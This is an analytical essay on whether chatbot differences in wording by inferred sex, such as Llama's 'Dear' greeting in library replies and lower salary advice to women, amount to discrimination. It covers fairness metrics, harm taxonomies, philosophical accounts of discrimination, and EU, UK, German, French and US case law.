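P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1)

Here Ŷ is the system's output and A is a protected attribute such as sex. If Ŷ is whether the output opens with "Dear", the two sides are 0.66 and 0.48, so Llama violates parity by 18 percentage points. Other forms of group fairness compare how often a system makes mistakes about each group, as Binns (2019) explains in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. They don't apply here, because there is no correct greeting.

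A chatbot can satisfy parity and still treat individuals very differently. Suppose it uses "Dear" for 80% of female undergraduates and 20% of female faculty, but for 20% of male undergraduates and 80% of male faculty. If both roles are equally common, half of the women and half of the men get "Dear". But a male undergraduate is only a quarter as likely to get it as a female undergraduate.

### Individual fairness

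Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a standard that rules out such cases. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) is the system's probability of giving x each possible outcome. D measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are, and d measures, from 0 to 1, how different the people are for the task at hand. The standard suits chatbots because it compares probabilities, so Sarah and David may get different greetings on a given day as long as each had nearly the same chance of a "Dear".

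One option for D is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities. If a woman gets "Dear" 66% of the time and a man 48% of the time, then

D = ½ × (|0.66 − 0.48| + |0.34 − 0.52|) = 0.18

The two rates are averages over many patrons. But because the researchers assigned names at random, an average gap of 18 points means that some women and men who were otherwise alike had chances at least 18 points apart. Llama would satisfy the condition only if d were 0.18 or more for such a pair, and few people would accept that sex alone makes two patrons that different for the purpose of a library greeting.

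However, the formula alone can't settle whether a difference is discrimination, because somebody has to choose d. Dwork and colleagues want this measure to be public and open to debate, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. A library would have to decide which facts about a patron may affect a reply, unless it gave every patron the same chance of getting each wording, for example by opening every reply with "Hello".

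### Counterfactual fairness

According to Kusner and colleagues, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Formally,

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible output y. X is everything else the system observes about the person, and U is the person's unobserved background, which stays fixed. The arrow means "set to". The left side is the probability of an output for the person as they are. The right side is the probability for the same person with a different sex, and with everything that their sex influences changed as well.

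Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that charges more for red cars. In their example, people of one race are more likely to drive red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer would overcharge them even if it ignored race.

A user's writing style could work like the red car. Suppose a woman hedges more than she would have if she had grown up male. A chatbot that never saw her name but wrote plainer replies to people who hedge would still be treating her differently because of her sex. Hiding names would not be enough to make the chatbot counterfactually fair.

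*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, a 2021 critique, argues that anyone applying the standard must first choose which imaginary worlds to compare. A name test uses a very simple one, in which only the signature changes. That is enough to show a violation here, because changing the signature changed the chance of a "Dear" by 18 points on average.

Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that a counterfactually fair system also meets parity, and that a system that meets parity needs only a trivial change to be counterfactually fair. Silva (2024) replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that parity compares the rates of groups, whereas counterfactual fairness is a causal claim about individuals.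 For example, the imaginary chatbot that reversed its greetings by role meets parity but isn't counterfactually fair, because changing an undergraduate's sex from female to male would cut the chance of a "Dear" from 80% to 20%.

### What these standards leave out

If sex is irrelevant to a greeting, Llama violates all three standards. But the calculations would be the same for a bank that approved 66% of women's loan applications and 48% of men's, because they measure only how differently a system treats people, not how much the difference matters to them.

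Passing a parity test on wording proves little about the quality of the answers, so Wang and colleagues call parity only a first screen.

Strict parity can penalise correct answers, because some questions have different answers for different groups. The US military draft, for example, applies to men but not to women. Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 tests of bias in language models and found that 32 of them reward models for ignoring differences between groups. They built new tests in which half of the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for treating them the same, so a model that always does one or the other fails half of the questions. By this approach, a good chatbot would tell Sarah and David different things about the draft but greet them in the same way.

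### When individual and group fairness seem to conflict

In the library audits, women and men had the same mix of roles and questions on average, but in a real library they may not. Suppose a chatbot uses "Dear" for 70% of undergraduates and 40% of faculty, whatever their sex. If 80% of the women who write in and 60% of the men are undergraduates, and the rest are faculty, then 64% of women and 58% of men get "Dear". The chatbot violates parity by 6 points, although it treats women and men in the same role alike.

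Binns argues that conflicts between individual and group fairness come from unstated assumptions, not from opposed principles. A woman and a man count as similar only if we ignore their sex, and the rule "treat similar people similarly" doesn't specify what to ignore. In his example, a college admissions panel believes that hardship lowers one group's entrance test scores by an average of 100 points. The panel could aim for equal admission rates, which is a group measure, or treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from anyone else, which is an individual measure. Both measures follow from the same belief about what caused the gap in scores.

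In the library example, how someone judges the 6-point gap should depend on why they believe fewer of the women are faculty. If the university has passed women over for promotion, a greeting that depends on rank reproduces a little of that unfairness. Otherwise, the gap is no cause for concern.

### Allocative and representational harm

To judge how serious a difference in wording is, we need to know what harm it does. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

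Researchers distinguish two main kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocative harm as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) adds three more kinds of harm, including quality-of-service harm, where a system works less well for some groups than for others.

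Advising women to ask for lower salaries is the most serious of the differences considered here. A woman who gets this advice has received worse service as soon as she reads it. Allocative harm follows if she takes the advice and her employer pays her less.

The slightly simpler and warmer replies that ChatGPT gave to users with female names are harder to classify. If a simpler explanation leaves out something the user needed, it is a quality-of-service harm. If it reflects an assumption that women understand less, it may also be a representational harm. If it is just as complete and easier to read, it may do no harm.

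The greeting withholds no money, opportunity or information, so any harm would have to be representational. A courteous greeting could still be harmful in this way. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) count flattering stereotypes as stereotypes and give benevolent sexism as an example. But they define stereotyping as presenting the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other people in some characteristic, and "Dear Sarah" attributes no characteristic to women. They don't even count "Sally is terrible at math" as stereotyping, because the sentence doesn't link Sally's ability to her sex.

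However, their definitions apply to single outputs, and Corvi and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover differences in how outputs are distributed. Llama's habit is such a difference, because somebody has to compare many replies, not just read one "Dear Sarah", to see it. An auditor could check every reply against the definitions, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the overall pattern does harm.

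*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers "negative or skewed representations" of groups. Its discussion includes condescending replies to people who write in non-standard dialects, so it covers how a chatbot treats its users. Greeting patrons with "Dear" would be a similar case if they found it condescending, but nobody has shown that they do.

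### What makes discrimination wrong

Philosophers disagree about whether discrimination is wrong because of its effects, its meaning or the attitude behind it. The answer matters when a chatbot writes "Dear", because the word's effects are unknown and a chatbot may have no attitudes.

For Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, to discriminate against people is, roughly, to treat them worse because they belong to a socially important group, and it is wrong because of how much worse off it makes people. Advising women to ask for lower salaries than men is a clear case, but the greeting isn't, because nobody knows whom it harms, if anyone.

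A critic could describe a firm that throws away a woman's application because of her sex. She then finds a better job elsewhere and ends up better off, but the firm still seems to have wronged her. A defender could answer that she was harmed anyway, because she lost a chance that male applicants had. But if a lost chance is always a harm, men who had less chance of a courteous greeting were harmed too, and the account separates serious cases from trivial ones less easily.

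Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, treats them as having less worth than others. In her view, whether an act demeans depends on what it means in its social setting. The motive behind it and the feelings of the person affected don't settle this.

This account applies easily to chatbots. Corvi and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no intentions, so the meaning of its replies depends on how people understand them. By ordinary conventions, "Dear Sarah" does not demean anyone, but "We open at nine, dear" might.

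The main difficulty is that people can understand the same words differently, as when one reader finds "Dear" respectful and another finds it condescending. A defender can reply that evidence, such as a survey of patrons, helps decide between these readings.

On Benjamin Eidelson's account, discrimination is wrong when it is disrespectful, meaning that it fails to give proper weight to someone's interests or to her standing as an individual who makes her own choices. One objection is that Llama can't disrespect anybody if it has no attitudes, so the account would excuse even the lower salaries. The best reply is that the people responsible for the chatbot can show disrespect. A company that knows its chatbot recommends lower salaries to women and doesn't bother to fix it shows little regard for their interests. A library that never thought to check its greetings has been careless at most.

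A related view is that discrimination fails to treat people as individuals. Binns points out that, taken strictly, this would condemn every automated decision, because a model gives the same output, or the same chances, to everyone with the same features. Generalising from a name is therefore wrong only if there is something wrong with the particular generalisation, such as the assumption that a woman will settle for less money.

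**Subordination and freedom.** Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can wrong people in several ways. It can subordinate them by marking their group as inferior, and it can deny them the freedom to make decisions about their lives without working around other people's assumptions about their group. A woman who has to hide her sex from a chatbot to get the same salary advice as a man lacks this freedom. The greeting imposes no comparable burden, but it could if Sarah started signing her emails "S. Chen" because she suspected the library took men more seriously.

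One objection is that the account may cover too much, since almost anything can make people self-conscious about their sex. A defender can reply that some decisions matter more than others. Being able to negotiate for a job without managing other people's assumptions matters more than being able to sign an email without a second thought.

All four accounts can explain what is wrong with the salary advice, but on present evidence none gives good grounds for calling "Dear" wrongful discrimination.

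### The argument from mildness

Wang and colleagues call the pattern mild because it affected only a salutation, no other word stood out, and it appeared in one model and one setting. The last reason shows that the pattern is uncommon, but doesn't make it any less serious for a university library that has chosen Llama.

The other two reasons show that the difference is small, but a small difference can still be discriminatory. An employer who pays women a dollar a year less than men for the same work is discriminating. The conclusion that the greeting isn't discriminatory needs a further premise, such as that it leaves nobody worse off or that it expresses nothing about women.

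**Scale.** If libraries used Llama to answer 100,000 emails from women a year, an 18-percentage-point gap would mean that 18,000 more replies began with "Dear" than if men had sent the emails. That number matters only if each greeting does at least a little harm, or if the pattern has an effect that no single greeting has.

Reinforcing a stereotype would be an effect of the second kind. Eloundou and colleagues also suggest that differences too subtle for any one user to notice could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate. Neither they nor the library researchers measured this, and it isn't obvious how it would happen, since a patron sees only her own replies. Staff who edit a chatbot's drafts might pick up its habits, or later models might learn them from its replies. A widely used model could also spread a habit more evenly than human librarians do, because their habits differ and partly cancel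 out.

**Accumulation.** At Llama's rates, a woman would get "Dear" in about 33 of 50 replies and a man in 24, which hardly seems a burden. Accumulation is more worrying when several kinds of difference disadvantage the same person. A woman might get simpler explanations from one chatbot, more hedging from another and a lower salary figure from a third, which together could affect her confidence or her choices. "Dear" was the only word that stood out in the library audits, so they showed no sign of such a combination within Llama's replies.

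If a chatbot uses "Dear" more often for women, calling this "bias against women" implies that women are worse off. They are if the greeting is patronising, but if it is a courtesy, men are worse off. Not knowing which is true doesn't mean the greeting is harmless, but it does affect the remedy. Using "Dear" less often for women would be a mistake if they like it, whereas giving everyone the same greeting would close the gap whichever group is worse off.

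The difference in greetings serves no known purpose, and a library could probably remove it with one line in the system prompt, so even a small chance of harm is reason enough to do so. This is a better argument for acting than any about how serious the gap is, and the library doesn't first have to decide whether the greeting is discrimination.

### Adapting to role and adapting to sex

Llama's use of "Dear" depended more on the patron's role than on the sex suggested by the name, by the rough measure used earlier. Wang and colleagues describe the models' adaptations to role as professional norms and see no discrimination in them, although the difference by role would be the more serious one if only size mattered.

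The strongest defence of this judgement is relevance. An outside user may not have access to the university's databases, and so may need different directions from a student. A professor who asks about a city's population may want to know how the census counted it. Patrons also stated their role, whereas Llama could only infer their sex from a name. (The October 2026 version of the second paper makes clear that the emails to public libraries stated a role too, so a missing role can't explain why the gap in "Dear" appeared only at universities.)

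Corvi and colleagues offer another reason for treating gender differently from university affiliation. Gender is among the factors that most influence how society sees people, but in a just world it would not affect their status or opportunities. University affiliation is part of a narrower kind of hierarchy that people usually join voluntarily and that generally lacks the same history of exclusion.

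Some adaptations to a user's role are easier to justify as relevant than others. A visitor might need different directions, but that doesn't explain why a chatbot should be less likely to greet them with "Dear". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that staff, alumni and outside users might find replies without "Dear" less welcoming, and that formal closings for faculty could reinforce the university's hierarchy. They leave each library to choose between keeping replies consistent and adapting them to the user's role.

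The American Library Association's code of ethics promises "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". A library can keep that promise while giving a professor and a first-year student different information, but the promise is harder to keep if courtesy depends on rank. The case for treating men and women consistently is even stronger, because a person's sex has no bearing on how to answer a question about a sports team or a city's population.

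### The case for personalisation

A simple example can test Eloundou and colleagues' case for adapting replies to a user's likely group. Suppose a library has equal numbers of women and men as patrons, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men prefer to be greeted with "Dear", while the rest prefer "Hi". If the library's chatbot greeted everyone with "Dear", 50% of patrons would get the greeting they prefer. If it used "Dear" for all women and "Hi" for all men, that share would rise to 60%.

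These preferences are invented, and even if they were real, the benefit of Llama's habit would be tiny. If all of its other replies had opened with "Hi", about 52% of patrons would have got their preferred greeting, 2 percentage points more than if everyone had got the same greeting.

Adapting by sex would also give 40% of women and 40% of men the wrong greeting because of what other people of their sex prefer. A chatbot could do better by asking each patron, or by remembering how they wanted to be addressed last time. The argument for personalisation therefore mostly supports learning what individuals want. Guessing from a name makes sense only if the chatbot can't ask, the guess is fairly accurate and a wrong guess does little harm.

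### Questions for telling style from discrimination

Five questions help separate a difference in style from discrimination. The table applies them to Llama's greeting, the lower salary recommendations, and a health handout that tells women about the heart attack symptoms they are more likely than men to have.

| Question | "Dear" in the library | Lower salary advice for women | Heart attack symptoms |
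|---|---|---|---|
| Is the difference larger than chance? | Yes | Yes, in several large experiments | Yes, the handout includes it on purpose |
| Is sex relevant to the task? | No | No, for the same job and experience | Yes, medical evidence supports it |
| Does anyone lose money, opportunity or useful information? | No sign of it | Yes, if she follows the advice | No, and leaving it out could delay treatment |
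| Does the wording demean or stereotype anyone? | Unknown, but unlikely | It may imply that women should expect less | No, if it keeps to the evidence |
| Would users lose anything if the difference disappeared? | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Judgement | Unjustified difference in style | Discrimination | Justified difference in substance |

Whether a difference is discriminatory depends largely on the second question. The difference in the handout is substantive, since it changes what the reader learns, but it isn't discriminatory, because her sex affects which symptoms she should know about. The difference in the greeting doesn't change what the patron learns, but no fact about women justifies it.

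Whether "Dear" is discriminatory depends most on the fourth answer. If a survey found that many women felt talked down to by the greeting, it would plausibly count as demeaning treatment, even though it is polite. If both women and men read it as a neutral formality, the library would still have a reason to make its greetings consistent, but little reason to apologise for the old ones.

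## How the law treats forms of address

A difference in wording can be unjustified and still be legal. Most laws against sex discrimination apply only if someone treats a person less favourably because of their sex or puts them at a disadvantage, and only in certain areas, such as work, housing or services. A court judging the library's "Dear" would have to decide whether either sex got a worse greeting and whether the law covers a library's email service.

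### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2004) sets out the EU's rules on sex discrimination in goods and services. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably, on grounds of sex, than someone else in a comparable situation. A gym that charges women more than men for the same membership discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. If the gym gives a discount only to people who work full time, and more women than men work part time, fewer women benefit. The gym can defend this rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

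American lawyers call the two kinds disparate treatment and disparate impact, but the terms don't match exactly. A disparate treatment claim generally requires proof that the defendant meant to treat people differently because of their sex, whereas in Britain the motive for direct discrimination is irrelevant, as the law firm Thompsons points out.

If a chatbot changed its greeting because a name suggested that the user was a woman, that would be direct discrimination, provided one greeting was worse than the other. The plainer drafts that GPT-4 wrote for people who hedge could be indirect discrimination if more of those people are women than men, but a claimant would still have to show that a plainer draft is a disadvantage.

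The directive compares only people in comparable situations, so medical advice can differ by sex. For example, under its preamble, differences in healthcare that result from physical differences between women and men are not discrimination. A handout that tells women about the heart attack symptoms they are more likely to have should therefore be lawful.

The directive covers services that companies and public bodies offer to the public, but not education, employment, or the content of media and advertising. A university library could argue that its chatbot is part of education, but a county library would find that harder to argue. Either could also point out that EU law normally counts only paid services as services. However, member states may protect people more widely than the directive requires.

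Statistics would matter early in a lawsuit. A claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant then has to prove that there was none. A name test with thousands of replies might provide such facts.

### "Separate but equal" in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex. Courts have had to decide whether different treatment can be less favourable when neither sex does worse overall.

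One important ruling concerns Al-Hijrah, an Islamic school for pupils aged 4 to 16. *Separate but not equal* (Barhey, 2017) describes how the school separated girls and boys from the age of nine in lessons, breaks, clubs and on school trips. School inspectors criticised this in a report, and the school went to court. According to Brick Court Chambers, a High Court judge found no discrimination because there was no evidence that boys and girls got a different standard of education.

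The Court of Appeal (2017) disagreed, because it considered each pupil individually instead of comparing the two groups. Each pupil had suffered a detriment because their own sex prevented them from mixing with pupils of the other sex, and the girls' and boys' losses did not cancel out. The court concluded that both "separate but equal" and "separate but different" treatment can be unlawful.

Courts had taken a more relaxed view of dress codes. In *Smith v Safeway*, a 1996 case discussed in *Al-Hijrah School* by Cloisters, a group of barristers, the court asked whether an employer's rules as a whole treated one sex less favourably. Rules that differed for women and men but were comparably strict did not do so. Cloisters suggests that the school ruling may affect how courts make such comparisons.

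If courts apply the Al-Hijrah school ruling to chatbots, a company could not defend lower salary recommendations for women by pointing out that its chatbot greets women more warmly. But every pupil at Al-Hijrah had lost contact with half of their schoolmates. A patron greeted with "Hi" would also have to identify a specific loss, and a different greeting alone would probably not be enough.

### A German bank's masculine forms

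German law has dealt with forms of address more directly. Marlies Krämer, whom DW describes as an 80-year-old customer of a savings bank in Saarbrücken, objected to being called "Kontoinhaber", the masculine word for an account holder, on the bank's forms. She wanted the bank to use the feminine "Kontoinhaberin" instead or as well.

A customer who objected to masculine nouns lost her case in the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court (*Urteil VI ZR 143/17*, 2018). The judges applied the General Equal Treatment Act, which defines direct discrimination much as the EU directive does. They held that whether treatment is less favourable depends on how a reasonable outsider would see it, not on how the customer feels. They reasoned that a masculine noun in ordinary German can refer to people of any sex, and that many German laws, including the constitution, use such nouns this way. The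 judges acknowledged that people have criticised this usage since the 1970s, but concluded that it shows no contempt for women. They therefore found no direct or indirect discrimination and no harassment.

Krämer also relied on her constitutional right to respect for her gender identity. This right binds the savings bank because it is a public body, so the bank must not address people in a way that contradicts their gender. But its staff already called her "Frau" in conversation and in personal letters, so the judges found no violation.

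A law in the state of Saarland requires public bodies, including this bank, to use gender-neutral terms on their forms or, failing that, both the feminine and the masculine, but the judges held that individuals can't sue to enforce it.

The ruling gives limited help to a chatbot's operator because it concerned standard forms, whereas a chatbot writes to one particular person. If a chatbot greeted Sarah as "Lieber Sarah", with the masculine ending, the operator could not rely on the argument that "Kontoinhaber" covers everybody. However, the reasonable-outsider test would probably apply to "Dear", so a woman who sued because the greeting made her feel patronised would need to show that a reasonable outsider would also see it as worse treatment.

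### Compulsory "Herr" or "Frau"

A nonbinary customer had more success against Deutsche Bahn, the German railway. According to *Trans people fight back against address with wrong gender pronouns and titles*, an account by BUG, the campaign group that supported the lawsuit, the railway's website required the customer to choose between "Herr" (Mr) and "Frau" (Ms) to buy a ticket. A regional court in Frankfurt found that this violated the customer's personality rights but was not discrimination.

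In June 2022, the Frankfurt appeal court went further and ruled that requiring customers to choose "Herr" or "Frau" was direct discrimination under the General Equal Treatment Act. *Monetary compensation if "Herr" or "Frau" is mandatory* (Lindloff, 2022) summarises the court's press release. The judges interpreted the Act's rules on everyday contracts broadly, to also protect people from obstacles to making a contract. The court ordered the railway's sales company to pay €1,000 and to stop requiring the choice. The company had about six months to change its online systems but had to comply immediately in personal messages.

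In setting the compensation, the judges considered that the customer had felt attacked when addressed as a man and that this had caused considerable distress. In the company's favour, they noted that it had not singled out this customer and that recognition of nonbinary people was recent. But other large companies had already adapted their systems, and this company had continued to address the customer as a man in individual messages.

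The company then tried to appeal, but the country's highest civil court refused to hear the case, largely without giving reasons (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024). The award therefore stands, though the court has not endorsed the reasoning behind it.

The bank and railway rulings are compatible. A reader can understand "Kontoinhaber" as any account holder, but "Herr" always identifies the person as a man. The railway customer also had to give false information to buy a ticket, while Krämer could use her account whatever term the forms used.

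A customer may get no remedy even when a court finds discrimination. In December 2021, the Karlsruhe appeal court decided a similar case about an online clothes shop. The law firm Härting reports that the court found discrimination against a nonbinary customer who could choose only between "Ms" and "Mr". But the trade association Handelsverband Bayern reports that the court refused an injunction, because the shop had since added a neutral option, and also refused compensation.

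A nonbinary job applicant brought a claim before a Berlin labour court after an employer's rejection email of February 2026 used the wrong form of address, although the applicant had asked for a neutral one. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the court dismissed the claim because the applicant had not really wanted the job. It left open whether the applicant had suffered a disadvantage.

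### Titles as personal data

In January 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on a similar question under data protection law. The French railway's sales company, SNCF Connect, made online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an LGBTI rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021, saying that addressing customers by title was normal practice.

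In *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data and to collect only what is necessary for its purpose. The court considered whether the company had a legal basis because it needed the customer's title to carry out their contract or to pursue a legitimate interest.

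On the contract, the judges accepted that a railway has to communicate with its passengers and may want to do so politely. But the company could be polite by using a general greeting that suits passengers of any gender, so it didn't need their titles to sell or provide a train journey.

The judges accepted that marketing can be a legitimate interest, but suggested that a company can personalise its messages with first names and surnames alone. The company and the French government also appealed to custom, but the judges rejected this argument because general greetings can be just as polite. They left the final assessment to the French court, including whether collecting titles created a risk of discrimination.

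France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, followed this ruling on 31 July 2025. It held that SNCF Connect may ask customers for a title but may not require one (*SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*). Customers who want to be called "Madame" can still choose that title.

The court decided *Mousse* under data protection law and did not rule that gendered greetings are discriminatory. A company could treat women and men equally well and still break data protection law by requiring information it doesn't need. A library therefore shouldn't make patrons state a title just so that its chatbot can greet them. The ruling is less strict about names, but the judges did not consider software that infers a person's gender from a name and changes its wording accordingly. It is unclear whether that inference needs its own justification under the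 GDPR.

A library that switches to one neutral greeting for everybody takes little legal risk. In *Keine Persönlichkeitsrechtsverletzung des Arbeitnehmers durch Empfang von gendersensibler Kommunikation* (2023), Munich's appeal court (OLG München) took the view that an employee's personality rights don't protect him from receiving messages in gender-sensitive language.

### The United States

American federal law is most developed for employment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans sex discrimination in the terms and conditions of a job. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the US Supreme Court settled how much harm an employee must show. Police sergeant Jatonya Muldrow said that her department had moved her from a plainclothes job in its intelligence division to a uniformed one because she was a woman. Bradley's *No More Adjectives… Just Some Harm* (2024) recounts that she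 also lost her vehicle and got a less regular schedule. Lower courts rejected her claim because the transfer had not put her at a "materially significant disadvantage".

All nine justices ruled in her favour. An employee must show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but the harm need not be significant. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but thought even this requirement unnecessary, because in his view a transfer based on sex is harmful in itself.

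Under this test, an employer could not excuse a lower salary offer by calling the difference small. But if an employer's chatbot opened its messages to women with "Dear" and those to men with "Hi", a female employee would have trouble naming a term or condition of her job that had got worse.

**Consumer services.** Federal protection outside work is patchy because Congress legislated for one sector at a time. Title II of the Civil Rights Act, which covers hotels, restaurants and theatres, bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion and national origin, but not sex. Separate laws ban sex discrimination in credit, housing and many health programmes. Title IX covers education programmes that receive federal money, so it could apply to a university library's chatbot. Private claimants under Title IX generally must prove intentional discrimination, however. No general federal law bans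 sex discrimination by a company that sells advice to consumers, but some state laws do. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, for example, covers sex discrimination by businesses of every kind.

**Disparate impact.** In employment, claimants can also challenge a neutral practice that harms one sex more than the other, unless the employer shows a business need for it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. This made the government less likely to bring a case, but the order could not repeal the law Congress passed, so employees can still sue.

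**State AI laws.** Several states have passed laws against discrimination by AI, mostly for high-stakes decisions. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. In 2025, Colorado postponed the law until June 2026. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order criticised Colorado's by name. The law's start date and duties have been in dispute since it passed, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on it.

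An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if doing so has the effect of discriminating.

Neither Colorado's 2024 definition nor the Illinois rule fits a librarian chatbot's greeting, because a greeting isn't a decision about the patron. Salary advice is closer to what they cover, but a chatbot that tells a job seeker what salary to request doesn't make the employer's decision. The Illinois rule would become relevant if an employer used the chatbot to decide what salary to offer.

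### Applying the tests to a chatbot

None of the rulings described here concerned a chatbot, so the following is analysis and not settled law.

Llama's use of "Dear" as a greeting would probably be lawful in the EU and Britain, because a court would have no good reason to see either "Dear" or "Hi" as worse treatment. A survey showing that most people found one of them disrespectful could change that. The condescending "We open at nine, dear" would be stronger evidence of less favourable treatment, but it would be unlikely to count as harassment, because the directive requires both a violation of dignity and an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment.

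A man who preferred "Dear" would also have trouble proving that his name was the reason he didn't get it. At Llama's rates, about 52 of every 100 men got no "Dear", and about 34 of the same 100 would have got none if they had signed with women's names. The name made the difference for at least 18 of the 52, or 35%, but nobody can tell which ones. A court could not conclude from these rates alone that any one man's name was more likely than not the cause. He could argue instead that the library had treated him less favourably by giving him a lower chance of a "Dear", which the name test shows. How courts would treat a difference in chances is uncertain, though the EU's rule on the burden of proof would help him.

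The less favourable treatment is easy to identify in the salary advice, because the chatbots tested by Born and colleagues recommended lower salaries to women than to men for the same job. To get substantial damages, a woman would probably have to show that she followed the advice and that her employer would have paid her more.

In the EU, a chatbot company could argue that the directive excludes employment matters. A user could reply that the company isn't her employer and that she is complaining about a service it offers to the public. Her argument seems stronger, but the question is open.

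**Who would be liable.** A chatbot can't be a defendant, so a claimant has to sue a person or organisation. The table shows the likely defendant and the main difficulty in three situations.

| Situation | Likely defendant | Main difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| A library's chatbot greets women and men differently | The library | Showing that one greeting is worse |
| A consumer chatbot recommends lower salaries to women | The company that offers the chatbot | In the EU, the exclusion of employment matters; in the US, the lack of a general federal law |
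| An employer uses a chatbot's figures and offers women less | The employer | Showing that sex caused the lower offer |

The developer of the model is harder to sue when someone else runs the chatbot. Meta publishes Llama for others to download and doesn't provide a service to the library's patrons. A library that bought its chatbot from a supplier might be able to recover its losses under their contract, but it would still be liable to the patron.

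In Britain, a library could be liable even if it hadn't noticed that its chatbot answered women differently from men, since its motive is irrelevant. In the United States, a claim that requires intent would probably fail if the library didn't know. The claim would be stronger if an audit had shown the library that its chatbot gave women worse answers and the library had kept using it because the people getting those answers were women. Knowing about a difference doesn't usually prove intent by itself.
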